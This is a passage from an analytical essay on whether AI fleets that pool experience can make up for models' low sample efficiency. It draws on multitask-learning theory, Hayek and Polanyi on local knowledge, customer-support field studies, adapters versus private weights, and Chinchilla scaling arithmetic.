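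Patel made a similar point about robots. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of demonstrations have not produced a model that can do complex, open-ended work. Yu and colleagues' results are consistent with this, but show how well a fleet can do on one fixed task. Six people operating the same type of robot by remote control packed the phone correctly in 75% of their attempts. Their individual success rates ranged from 25% to 95%, so the fleet-trained model, at 98.3%, did slightly better than the best operator. That model had to learn the stool in a separate run.

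## When lessons from one place help in another

Robots that pack the same phone into the same box can each use nearly everything the others learn. Office jobs overlap less. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel recalls a dinner where a biologist said part of her work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was really a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that training a model for this task would be easy. Patel objects that each lab prepares its slides in its own way, and that it isn't worth building a training process for every small task in every lab.

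Both are partly right. Macrophages look much the same everywhere, so a model could learn to recognize them from the slides of a thousand labs. But the way one lab's method changes their appearance is specific to that lab. How much pooling helps depends on how much of a task requires each kind of knowledge, and there is a body of theory for calculating this.

### What workplaces have in common

Baxter (2011), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*, studied a neural network that learns n related tasks at once. Some of its weights, W in number, turn the raw input into features that every task uses. Each task also has about k weights of its own, which combine the features into an answer. The number of examples needed from each task then grows roughly in proportion to

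k + W ÷ n.

As the number of tasks increases, the second term shrinks toward zero, but k stays the same.

Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, found the same split in a model's error. In their simplest case, d measurements describe each example, and k combinations of those measurements matter in every workplace. Suppose n workplaces have supplied m examples each, and a new workplace also has m examples. Leaving out constants and the amount of noise, the error at the new workplace is at most about

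dk ÷ (mn) + k ÷ m.

Each term is a number of unknowns divided by the number of examples that help to estimate them. Defining the shared features takes dk numbers, and all mn examples help to estimate those. Only the new workplace's own m examples help to estimate its k weights. If it learned alone, it would have to estimate d numbers from m examples, with an error of about d ÷ m.

Suppose a bookkeeping entry has 100 measured properties, such as its amount and date, and five combinations of these properties matter. Each workplace has 200 examples.

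| Other workplaces | Shared part of the error | Particular part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (learning alone) | – | – | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 0.275 |
| 100 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | 0.00025 | 0.025 | 0.02525 |

Going from 10 workplaces to 10,000 cuts the error by a factor of 11, and most of that gain comes from the first hundred. Beyond 10,000, more workplaces make almost no difference. But if the new workplace had 400 examples instead of 200, its error would fall by about half, to 0.01275. Without pooling, it would need 4,000 examples instead of 200 to reach an error of 0.025, so in this case pooling cuts the number of examples it must collect itself by 95%.

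Du and colleagues assume that one set of features suits every workplace, including the new one, and that the earlier workplaces together used every feature. If none of the fleet's clients dealt in foreign currency, the fleet can't learn from their records which details of a currency entry matter. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) extends the result to a wider class of models, including deep neural networks, and adds a measure of how diverse the earlier tasks were. Halving that diversity doubles the part of the error bound that comes from learning the shared features.

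The guarantee is weaker if the developer knows only that the workplaces are a random sample. Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes (2015) made that assumption in *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning*, and their bound for a new task can't fall to zero unless the number of earlier tasks keeps growing. Du and colleagues point out that this is unavoidable in the worst case, however many examples each task provides. A developer with records from ten firms may therefore learn more about an eleventh by signing up new firms than by collecting more records from the same ten.

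Real networks can do much better than these guarantees. Baxter describes an experiment in which features trained on 400 Japanese characters were good enough to recognize about 2,600 others. His theory could guarantee such a result only with roughly as many training characters as the features had weights, which was several hundred thousand. But the average error can be low even when some workplaces have high error. If the shared features allow an average error of 2% across all workplaces, the theory guarantees only that at most one workplace in ten has an error of 20% or worse.

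### When a workplace should learn alone

In these calculations, every workplace has some weights of its own. A fleet in which all copies run identical weights has none. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Estimation for Personalized Federated Learning*, compared two extremes. In one, all sites train a single model by federated averaging. In the other, each site trains only on its own data. They measured the difference between sites by R², which limits how far each site's ideal weights can lie from the average of all the sites' ideal weights. With n sites and m examples at each, again leaving out constants, the errors are

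1 ÷ (mn) + R² for one shared model, and

1 ÷ m for each site alone.

Pooling shrinks the first term, but giving every site the same model adds R² to the error. With many sites, pooling is better than learning alone when R² is below about 1 ÷ m and worse when it is above.

Suppose R² is 0.001 and there are a thousand firms. With 200 examples per firm, the shared model has an error of about 0.001 and a model trained on one firm's examples has an error of 0.005, so the firms should pool. With 2,000 examples per firm, the shared model's error is still about 0.001, but the single-firm model's error falls to 0.0005. Adding more firms wouldn't change this, because R² stays the same. So the shared model is most useful to a firm that has just started using it, and could be less accurate than the firm's own model once the firm has enough examples.

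Chen and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, no method can beat the better of these two by more than a constant factor. A developer who doesn't know R² can train both ways, test both models on held-out examples and use the better one.

The proof assumes that the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, is smooth, bounded and strongly convex, meaning that it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. Neural networks don't satisfy this. The proof also assumes that the sites have similar amounts of data. Chen and colleagues warn that the constants they leave out are crucial in practice and that more sophisticated methods may do better. One such method, training a shared model and then fine-tuning it at each site, is also optimal in their sense under some further conditions.

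"Learn alone" is too strong as practical advice, even for very simple problems. Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Model Averaging*, studied the estimation of a single average and found that mixing in at least a little of the shared estimate always helps. To see why, let v be the expected squared error of a firm's own estimate, and let the fleet's estimate be off by Δ for that firm, with so many records behind it that chance hardly matters. If the firm gives the fleet's estimate a weight of λ, the expected squared error is

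(1 − λ)² v + λ² Δ²,

which is lowest at λ = v ÷ (v + Δ²). If v is 0.005 and Δ² is 0.02, the firm's own estimate is four times as good as the fleet's, but a mixture with 20% of the fleet's estimate has an error of only 0.004.

Language models can also use context to get around the threshold. Chen and colleagues' shared model has to give the same answer to the same input at every site, but a language model's input can include the firm's name and notes about its habits, so one set of weights can learn to post rebates differently for different clients. Differences between workplaces do the most harm when the context doesn't identify the workplace, and some of what makes a workplace unusual is never written down.

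### What the next thousand copies add

In Patel's example of the AI consultants, each additional thousand copies learn less than the thousand before. He wouldn't be surprised if the gains followed a power law in the number of copies, similar to the one for pre-training, where each further improvement takes several times as much data and computing as the last. He also points out that earlier supposed advantages of this kind, such as having more chat users, have done little to help one AI company get far ahead of the others.

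One reply is that many jobs have a long tail of rare cases. Copies that do consulting may run out of new situations fairly soon, but in scientific research even the billionth copy might see something important that the others had missed.

A simple model shows how much depends on the tail. Rank the kinds of case in a job from most to least common, and let the probability of the kind with rank r be proportional to 1 ÷ r^a. A smaller exponent a means a longer tail. If p_r is that probability, the number of different kinds a fleet has seen after x cases is on average

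Σ [1 − (1 − p_r)^x],

which grows roughly in proportion to x^(1/a). The table assumes that each copy handles 1,000 cases.

| | Short tail (a = 2) | Long tail (a = 1.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds the first copy sees | 43 | 340 |
| Kinds the first 1,000 copies see | 1,380 | 85,500 |
| New kinds from the next 1,000 copies | 570 | 63,400 |
| New kinds from the millionth copy | 0.02 | 17 |
| Chance that the next case is new to a fleet of 1,000 | 0.07% | 7% |
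| Chance that the next case is new to a fleet of a million | 0.002% | 1.7% |

Patel is right about the millionth consultant if the tail is short, because that consultant has about a one in 50 chance of seeing anything new, but with the long tail the millionth copy still sees 17 new kinds of case. The last two rows also fit his guess about a power law, because the chance of a new case is proportional to x^(1/a − 1). Making the fleet a thousand times larger cuts that chance by a factor of 32 with the short tail, but only four with the long one.

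A long tail is therefore a good reason to keep adding copies, but it also limits what the fleet can do. About every three days, an office worker who handles 20 cases a day would meet one that none of the million copies had seen. Someone who learns quickly on the spot would cope with such cases better than a model that has to wait for the next release.

These exponents are illustrative rather than measured. Whether a case counts as a new kind also depends on the learner. A model that understands why a rebate reduces the cost of goods may treat an unfamiliar discount as a variation on something it knows. Slow learners also need repetition, so the fleet will have learned fewer kinds than it has seen.

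### A world too big to prepare for

Sutton and Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder at the company Oak Lab, doubt that any amount of preparation is enough. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview, they explain what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore a rough approximation. The most useful approximation fits the part of the world the agent is in, so the agent has to keep learning as its situation changes. Sutton says nobody can simulate in advance, for example, the thoughts of the people he is talking to or the wear in a particular robot's motors.

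Javed applies this to Cursor. He accepts that its models learn continually, but thinks pooling is inefficient for a user who wants to teach the model something specific without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns. He adds that Cursor's large batches protect the model from forgetting, which would be severe if it updated on one example at a time. Sutton thinks this problem can be solved by giving each weight its own learning speed, very slow for most, and continually adding new units to the network. Javed says that a developer would have to train a new model this way from the start, so it isn't a quick fix for existing ones.

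Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) state the hypothesis mathematically in *The World Is Bigger!*. Their agent is a program running inside a simulated world, such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn black or white according to fixed rules. The world always has more capacity than any agent in it, so making the agent larger never removes the constraint. Agents score higher the more complex their future behavior is, provided it can be predicted from past experience, and an agent that stops learning always falls short on this measure. But the measure rewards continued learning, so the conclusion is partly built in. Firms want accurate books from their bookkeeping copies, not ever more complex behavior. The experiments are more informative about today's technology. Ordinary deep networks struggled to keep adapting, while simpler linear networks did better as they grew.

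*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts this view with the platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that models trained on increasingly varied data converge on the same picture of reality. If so, an agent trained in a wide enough range of simulated worlds should manage in the real world without further practice.

The two hypotheses may each be right about different things. The rules of double-entry bookkeeping are the same in every firm, so a model can learn them almost anywhere. But no amount of data from elsewhere shows whether a particular supplier writes the day or the month first, because the supplier could have chosen either.

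The big world hypothesis is compatible with sharing. Sutton expects that people will copy a trained robot instead of teaching each new one from scratch, and that the copies will keep learning. A fleet that retrains every month also keeps learning. The hypothesis is a stronger argument against relying on shared updates alone, since those fit the model to all its users at once and reach each of them late.

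### Work that leaves no practice data

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues that models get good at what they practice, and that for most work the data to practice on doesn't exist. Programming is an exception because the code on the internet is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of someone doing the job step by step. Reed writes, "There is no Github for closing a Series B" (a start-up's second big round of investment). Better sample efficiency, which means a smaller k in the formula T × k / N, doesn't help here, because if N is zero the fleet never learns.

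Reed doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because developers would struggle to tell whether a model was really improving at a skill they could measure only indirectly. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Reed notes that almost half the solutions that automatic graders accepted on SWE-bench, a programming test, would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. Markets pose a further problem because customers reveal what they want only by making choices, so that information isn't recorded anywhere until somebody offers them the product.

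One of Reed's weaker examples is the card game Dominion. He says that Claude writes well about its strategy but isn't great at playing it. This illustrates the gap between commentary and practice, but because the game has written rules, a developer could close that gap by having copies play each other millions of times. A negotiation is a better example because no rulebook describes how the other side will react.

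Reed argues against the idea that AI could become superintelligent inside a data center by automating AI research. He concludes that the missing data will come from using models throughout the economy, so his essay is more an argument for fleet learning than against it. The need for this data also explains why developers might pay customers well for their records or, as Reed suggests, take over whole lines of business to get the practice. But he mentions that work may change in response to AI, which would be a problem for a fleet too. If copies wrote most bids for public contracts, officials might start judging bids differently, and records of past successes would become less useful.

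### Whether practice on one task improves another

Missing data would matter less if reinforcement learning on some tasks also made a model better at others. In May 2026 Reed wrote that he had seen no compelling evidence of this, after more than a year of heavy use of the method by AI companies. He cites Mechanize, which builds practice environments for AI developers and says that each one takes an engineer about a week and corrects one observed failure in a leading model. Patel draws a similar conclusion from the large sums AI companies spend teaching models to use web browsers and Excel. He argues that they wouldn't pay for this if they expected models to pick up such skills by themselves.

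That is only indirect evidence, because practicing a common skill directly might still be quicker even if skills carried over well. The developer also pays for that practice only once for all copies. Patel accepts this argument for browsers and other common tools, but doubts it for skills that only one company needs.

Most direct evidence for transfer comes from closely related tasks. *Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* (2025) proves that learning shared features across several reinforcement learning tasks reduces the experience needed for each, and confirms this in experiments with neural networks. The proofs cover simple settings such as bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The tasks are also designed to share a structure.

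Some of the systems described earlier fit this pattern. Composer 2's gains after training in simulated sessions suggest that practice carries over from one programming task to another. EvoLib's shared lessons helped with practical programming but not with competitive programming, where each problem tends to need its own trick. AGIBOT's robots recovered quickly at new sites, as one would expect if most of their skill was general and a small part was specific to each site.

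None of these results shows that practice at programming makes a model better at negotiating a lease. In Du and colleagues' terms, it would help only if the two tasks shared features, such as keeping track of a long list of conditions. A developer could measure this by repeating Baxter's experiment with occupations in place of Japanese characters. The developer would train a model on records from 20 occupations, count how many examples the model then needed to learn one it had never practiced, and repeat the test with 40. If the model needed fewer examples after training on 40, the occupations would have more in common than Reed expects.

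## Knowledge that stays in one workplace

Some of the knowledge in every job is specific to one workplace, however much occupations have in common. Philosophers and economists discussed why such knowledge is hard to pass on long before anyone tried to pool it in a model's weights.

### Polanyi and Hayek

*Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with the observation that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can stay upright without being able to explain how, or while believing a wrong explanation. Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, thought the same was true of recognizing things. Medical students read about symptoms in textbooks but learn to identify a disease only at the bedside. British police built likenesses of suspects from a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features, but the result was only one clue among others. In his account, people rely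 on details while attending to the whole that the details form, which is why a batter who looks at the bat instead of the ball misses the stroke.

But knowledge that nobody can put into words may still be learnable from examples. Polanyi describes experiments in which people saw nonsense syllables, some followed by an electric shock. They came to expect the shock at the right syllables but named the wrong ones when asked. Anyone with a record of the syllables and shocks could have worked out the rule. Training on records can therefore pick up tacit knowledge if the records contain the cues. In another of Polanyi's examples, the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs hesitated over photographs of a suspected accomplice and recognized him only in a film of him walking. A model trained only on photographs could not have learned that walk, because photographs don't show movement.

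The economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), where he described "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include knowing of a machine that stands idle part of the time, surplus stock that could cover a break in supply, and a ship about to sail half empty. Most of this knowledge can be stated in a sentence, but it is hard to centralize because it is scattered among many people and keeps changing, and because statistics lump together things that differ in location or quality. Hayek concluded that the "man on the spot" should make the decisions. That person needs only a little information from elsewhere, and prices supply much of it. When tin becomes scarce, its users need to know that it costs more, but not what caused the scarcity.

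### Why pooled retraining misses it

Some local knowledge never gets into a record. A bookkeeper phones a client about an unpaid invoice, hears him hesitate, and sets money aside for a bad debt. The ledger shows the entry but not the hesitation. A larger fleet doesn't help, because other firms' ledgers would also lack such cues. The firm could record its calls, if clients agree, or let a copy listen to them. Otherwise it has to leave such judgments to the person who makes the call.

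Sometimes the record exists but isn't allowed to leave the firm. For example, a bank's files record why it turned down a borrower, but its contract keeps those files out of shared training. The AI copies working at the bank can still learn from the files, through notes or weights that only the bank uses.

Other knowledge is right in one workplace and wrong in another. One firm pays its suppliers as soon as an invoice arrives, while another waits until the due date so that it can keep its cash in the bank longer. A developer could train a model on both firms' records, but the model also needs to be told which firm it is working for.

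Finally, some knowledge expires before the next release. For example, the manager who approves payments may be away until Thursday, with a colleague standing in. By the time an update reaches the copies, the manager is back, and a model that learned about the stand-in would send invoices to the wrong person. A note with an end date works better, and looking up the staff calendar works better still. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* points out that tasks requiring judgment differ from day to day even for the same person, so this kind of knowledge may make up a large part of ordinary work.

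One fact can have several of these problems. A confidential discount that ends in March has to stay inside the firm and will go out of date. Training it into private weights would keep it inside the firm, but the weights would still contain it after March, so a private note is the better choice.

### Two firms with opposite rules

Suppose Firm A sends each invoice to the manager who ordered the goods, because she knows whether they arrived. Firm B never lets that manager approve the invoice, to make fraud harder, and sends it to the finance director. The invoices look alike. Let s be the share of training records that come from firms like A, and q the probability that the model sends an invoice to the ordering manager. Training minimizes the average error

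−s log q − (1 − s) log(1 − q),

which is lowest when q = s. If the firms supply equal numbers of records, the model makes the wrong choice half the time at both. If 900 firms follow A's rule and 100 follow B's, it is wrong 10% of the time at the 900 and 90% of the time at the 100. Setting the model to always pick its likeliest answer would make it right every time at the 900 firms and wrong every time at the others. Adding records in the same proportions changes nothing, because s stays the same.

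Averaging the weights of separately trained copies also fails. Suppose a single weight w sets the probability of choosing the ordering manager, which is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−w). Firm A's copy trains until w is 4, which gives 98%, and Firm B's until w is −4, which gives 2%. Each copy has learned its own firm's rule almost perfectly, but the average weight is 0, which gives 50% and follows neither rule. Similarly, if one firm requires a second signature above $1,000 and the other above $10,000, the average limit is $5,500, which neither firm uses.

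As with rebates, naming the firm in every record or including its written approval rule removes the conflict, because q can then be close to 1 for one firm and close to 0 for the other. The model has no records from a firm that has just signed up, but it can still learn from the pooled records that firms differ on this point. A well-trained copy would look for the new firm's rule, or ask about it, before sending its first invoice.

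### What the best support agents know

The best evidence that a model can spread tacit knowledge comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small businesses' questions about one company's software. The company gave some agents an AI assistant that read each chat as it happened and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore.

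The developer had fine-tuned a GPT model on the company's past chats, along with records of whether the agent had solved the problem, how long it took, and whether the company considered that agent a top performer. Good agents, for instance, calm angry customers and ask more questions before deciding what is wrong. The model could learn these habits from the chats, so nobody had to write them down as rules.

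Agents received the assistant at different times, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, partly because only two people gave the required training. This let the researchers compare agents who had just received it with agents who hadn't yet, using records of 3 million chats. The assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average, and by about 30% among less skilled and less experienced agents. With its help, agents with two months' experience did as well as unassisted agents with more than six. The most skilled agents gained little, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

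Part of the gain could have come from the assistant's links to technical documents, or from fluent English that any language model could supply. But less skilled agents also began to write more like skilled ones. During outages, agents who had used the assistant still worked faster than they had before it was introduced, especially those who had followed its suggestions closely. Both results suggest that some of the best agents' practices had spread to other agents.

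The knowledge stayed within one company, whose agents all answered similar questions in writing, so none of the four obstacles was serious. The assistant also made no suggestion when it had too little training data. In the published version of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report the largest gains for moderately rare problems, which an individual agent seldom sees but still come up often enough in the company's records.

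The evidence is less encouraging about harder problems. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that AI assistance shortened chats and raised customers' ratings but didn't reduce how many customers came back within three days. A pleasant manner may therefore spread more easily than the ability to solve customers' problems. The assistance also disrupted the work of top performers.

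The supply of good examples may also shrink over time. The top agents in the first study followed the assistant's suggestions more and more, even though these made their chats slightly worse. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that if the best workers contribute fewer original answers, later versions of the model may be less able to solve new problems. They ask whether firms should pay workers for the data they provide.

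### What pizza stores didn't share

Businesses don't always learn from each other even when they do the same work. Darr, Argote and Epple's *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* (1995) followed 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania week by week for a year and a half. All belonged to the same chain, but ten franchisees owned them. As stores gained experience, the cost of making each pizza fell significantly. Stores also benefited from the experience of stores with the same owner, but not from that of stores with different owners. The stores quickly lost what they had learned.

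These stores shared a brand and a region, so a way to waste less dough in one should have worked in most of the others. It probably didn't spread between owners because they had little contact and little reason to help each other. An AI developer could in principle avoid this problem by training on every owner's records, unless contracts forbade it. A model also wouldn't lose knowledge when employees quit, but if the stores' lessons faded quickly because conditions changed, the model would need updating just as often.

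Even restaurants with the same owner don't always benefit from each other's experience. *Franchising, Ownership, and Experience* looked at which pizza restaurants in Texas failed. Restaurants whose owners had several units benefited from the owner's experience nearby, but not from experience gained far away. The same was true of the chains' experience. This study measured survival and the Pennsylvania one measured costs, so they aren't directly comparable. But survival depends partly on knowing the local customers, rents and competitors, and a distant store's records contain little about those. Pooling might spread the method for saving dough across the whole chain without helping an owner choose a location.

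### Whether AI moves decisions to headquarters

Hayek's argument depends on local knowledge staying local. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society* that powerful AI weakens that argument by recording knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads and by letting a headquarters process far more of it.

Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés in the same chain. A number λ measures how much more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters coordinates both cafés, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value that the manager could get without headquarters. Central ownership is sure to be better when

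λ > 1 + 3α.

If α is 0.2, coordination has to make the effort worth more than 1.6 times as much. This threshold applies only if headquarters can use what the managers know. If it can't, a café is worthless to headquarters without its manager. She should then own the café, because an owner has more reason to learn the neighborhood's tastes. AI that records those tastes removes this reason for local ownership.

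The condition for N cafés, when headquarters can keep track of only K of them, is

λ > (N ÷ K) × [1 + α(N + 1) ÷ (N − 1)].

With 1,000 cafés and α still at 0.2, λ must be above 12 if headquarters can follow 100 of them, but only above 1.2 if AI lets it follow them all.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to companies that centralized decisions long before language models. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each store when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. From 1987, Walmart used a satellite network to track sales in every store, and central managers decided what each store would stock. Both cases support the claim about Hayek's kind of knowledge, because surplus stock is now an entry in a database. They are weaker evidence about Polanyi's kind, since sales and stock are easy to count.

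*Context Engineering*, an essay by someone who builds AI systems for legal work, replies that the model treats recording as all-or-nothing, lossless and free. In its example, a start-up spent three years accepting risky contract terms to win customers. An AI model trained on those contracts would learn that the terms are normal. Someone who was there at the time has to mark them as exceptions, and the files don't contain that person's judgment. The essay adds that training freezes knowledge while local conditions keep changing. It expects stable professional knowledge to become centralized and changing details to stay local, but accepts that this prediction would be wrong if training could keep up with a firm's latest judgments.

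The reply is right that records need interpretation, but how much this matters depends on how often the interpretation changes. A lawyer can label three years of old contracts in one note, but if the firm changes its negotiating position every week, someone has to keep explaining it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that people may keep an advantage in rare cases and in reading others' moods, and that privacy laws may block the central collection of data. They expect fewer cases to resist central control as AI improves.

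Knowledge can also flow the other way. Goldfarb notes in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization* that a franchise's headquarters also has tacit knowledge, such as how to market a product or run a supply chain. AI could pass this on to local owners, who would then need headquarters less. The customer-support results fit this view, because the newest agents gained the most from what the best ones knew. Keeping a fleet's knowledge in one set of weights doesn't determine who makes the decisions. A store owner could use the shared model's demand forecast and still choose her own menu.

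### Notes, adapters and private weights

Instead of bringing every lesson to the center, a developer can give each customer something of its own.

| | Notes | Adapter | Full set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can hold | Facts and rules that someone can state | Habits that show up in many examples | The same, with room for larger changes |
| Main running cost | Rereading the notes | Reading a few extra weights | Reading a whole separate model |
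| When a new shared model arrives | The notes usually still work | The adapter needs retraining | The customer must retrain or stay on the old model |

Private weights are expensive to run because few texts share them. To generate each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and one reading can serve many texts, or sequences, at once. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 must generate more than 2,400 sequences at once to use the hardware fully. One person with private weights might be generating only one, and Patel puts the penalty at 100 times or more.

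A simple calculation shows where such figures come from. Let c be the time the chip needs to calculate the next token of one sequence. If 2,400 sequences are just enough to keep the chip busy, reading all the weights takes 2,400c. Reading and calculating can overlap, so with n sequences the time per token is

c × 2,400 ÷ n,

until n reaches 2,400, after which it stays at c. A firm that runs 100 sequences on its own weights therefore pays about 24 times the normal cost, and a firm that runs 600 pays four times. For one user the formula gives 2,400, but that is too high. DeepSeek V3 uses only about an eighteenth of its weights for any one token, so a chip writing a single sequence has much less to read, and the penalty falls to about 130.

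Few firms are large enough to avoid the penalty. If each employee's copy were generating text for a quarter of the working day, a firm would need 9,600 employees to keep 2,400 sequences running at once. Patel concludes that the economics of private weights strongly favor big organizations.

His estimate applies only if a customer's knowledge needs a full set of weights and won't fit into an adapter. Suppose one layer of the model multiplies its input x by a table of weights W with 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, or 64 million numbers. With an adapter, the output is

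Wx + U(Vx),

where V has 4 rows and 8,000 columns, and U has 8,000 rows and 4 columns. Together they contain 64,000 numbers, a thousandth as many as W. The chip can calculate Wx for all customers in one batch and then add each customer's correction.

If 2,400 customers each run one sequence with their own adapter, reading the adapters takes at most 2,400 ÷ 1,000 = 2.4 times as long as reading the shared weights. Each step then takes at most 3.4 times as long as it would without adapters, whereas private weights would make it take 100 times as long or more. If 240 customers run ten sequences each, that limit falls to 1.24 times. Larger adapters take longer to read, and real systems have other overheads, but personal adapters are much closer to practical than personal models.

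Nobody yet knows how much of a job an adapter can store. Space is probably not the main limit. An adapter with a thousandth as many weights as DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion, would have 671 million, or about 170 for every word an employee takes in during a year at work. But the adapter described above can change each layer's output in only four independent ways, and a small firm may never supply enough examples for its adapter to improve much on the shared model.

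Adapters also create work for the developer. An adapter corrects one set of shared weights, so the developer must retrain and test every customer's adapter whenever it releases a new model. If new models arrive every ten weeks, a thousand customers need about 5,000 adapters a year. But a fault in one adapter affects only one customer. Patel expects AIs to become more varied as they learn from different experience, whereas today there are fewer than five prominent ones and they are much alike. With more variety, the same accounting error would be less likely to appear at every firm.

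### Fleet learning or individual learning

A copy learns individually when its adapter is trained on one bookkeeper's corrections and used only for her work. If 500 copies at a bank train and use one adapter together, that is fleet learning on a smaller scale, like the pizza stores that shared an owner. A single copy could combine both adapters with weights shared by every customer. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes similar specialized agents that combine a "cognitive core" (AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's term) with the knowledge and skills for a particular job.

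How fast a private adapter learns depends on how many copies the customer has, because N in the formula T × k / N can be no larger than that number. If k is 1,000, the bank's 500 copies need twice as long as an employee to learn something about the bank, and a small firm's five copies need 200 times as long. Pooling across the wider fleet can still help. In the earlier bookkeeping calculation, it cut the number of local examples needed by 95%. The same reduction here would lower k to 50, but the five copies would still need five years to learn what an employee learns in six months.

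## Whether pooling makes human-like sample efficiency unnecessary

The small firm's five copies need five years because a model learns much less from each example than a person does. Whether pooling can make up for this depends on how much less the model learns and how often each kind of task comes up.

### The size of the gap

In June 2026, Patel put the gap between a person's data and a leading model's at close to a million times. This compares a person's 200 million tokens with the tens to hundreds of trillions that Dwarkesh Podcast gives for a leading model's training. A gap of a million would mean 200 trillion training tokens. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, lists open models that trained on about 15 to 40 trillion tokens, or 75,000 to 200,000 times the figure for a person.

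The effort needed to add one skill to a trained model matters more for pooling. As evidence of that effort, Patel points to what AI companies pay for. Each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write sample answers and grading rules. Some of the job listings for this work are for people who can turn old files into polished Word documents. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts each problem hundreds or thousands of times, while a student might practice it once or twice.

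A common objection is that evolution did most of people's training. Patel replies that the genome is too small for that. Its 3 billion letters hold two bits each, or 750 megabytes in all, and only 1 to 2% of them code for proteins. The weights of a trillion-weight model take up more than 2,500 times as much space. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings for learning and the drives that steer it.

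The LessWrong essay argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, because people bring years of knowledge to any new task. It cites a 2018 experiment by Dubey and colleagues, in which people finished a simple platform game in under two minutes. When the researchers disguised objects such as ladders and monsters so that players couldn't recognize them, finishing took more than 20 minutes. Most of the disguises had little effect on a software agent that lacked this prior knowledge. Prior knowledge evidently matters a great deal, but it made people only about ten times faster in this game, far less than a factor of a million.

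The essay's author also estimates that by age 12, a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as the largest open text collection contains. Byrnes replied in the comments that people born blind are about as capable as anyone else at tasks that don't need sight, even though vision makes up more than 99% of sensory data by his estimate. His argument resembles Patel's about deaf people. He added that no existing algorithm could spend 18 years gathering varied experience and then learn to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could drive as well as a person after about two years of driving experience, which is still far more practice than a teenager gets.

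### What a larger model would gain

Another objection is that models are too small. The brain has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its cells. If each counts as one weight, that is about 15 times the rumored size of Claude Mythos. Larger models do need less data, but Patel uses a well-known formula to argue that size can't close the gap in sample efficiency.

Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, including one called Chinchilla, and fitted their prediction error L to

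L = E + A ÷ W^α + B ÷ D^β,

where W is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. E is the error that remains even for a perfect model, because text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are penalties for having too few weights and too little data.

Training cost is roughly proportional to W × D. For a given cost, the error is lowest when a 1% increase in weights would help exactly as much as a 1% increase in data, which means

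α × A ÷ W^α = β × B ÷ D^β.

If the data penalty is b, the size penalty is then (β ÷ α) × b. Unlimited weights would remove the size penalty, so the data penalty could grow from b to b × (1 + β ÷ α) without making the model worse. Because that penalty is proportional to 1 ÷ D^β, the model could manage with less data by a factor of

(1 + β ÷ α)^(1/β).

Under the Chinchilla scaling law, giving a compute-optimal model unlimited weights would cut the data it needs by a factor of about 8.5, using the published exponents α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the original fit had stopped too early, and their corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give a factor of 7.1. Patel's figure of about ten is therefore slightly too favorable to the objection that the brain needs less data because it is larger. By the published formula, a brain-sized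 model, with 15 times as many weights, would need about a quarter as much data. Even unlimited weights would only shrink a 200,000-fold gap in data to about 24,000-fold.

The calculation assumes that the developer balanced weights and data in this way. Developers often train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run. If a model was trained on ten times as much text as the balance requires, unlimited weights would cut the data needed by a factor of about 29. This reduction is larger than Patel allows but still leaves most of the gap.

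### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes one way of training, and other methods get more from the same text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) limited the text to 200 million tokens, the amount Patel assumes for a person, and put no limit on computing. The best recipe repeated the text, used larger models and combined the predictions of several separately trained models. By the study's estimate, it could use 5.17 times less data than a standard recipe and perform as well. This gain can't be multiplied by the 8.5, because both figures include the benefit of larger models.

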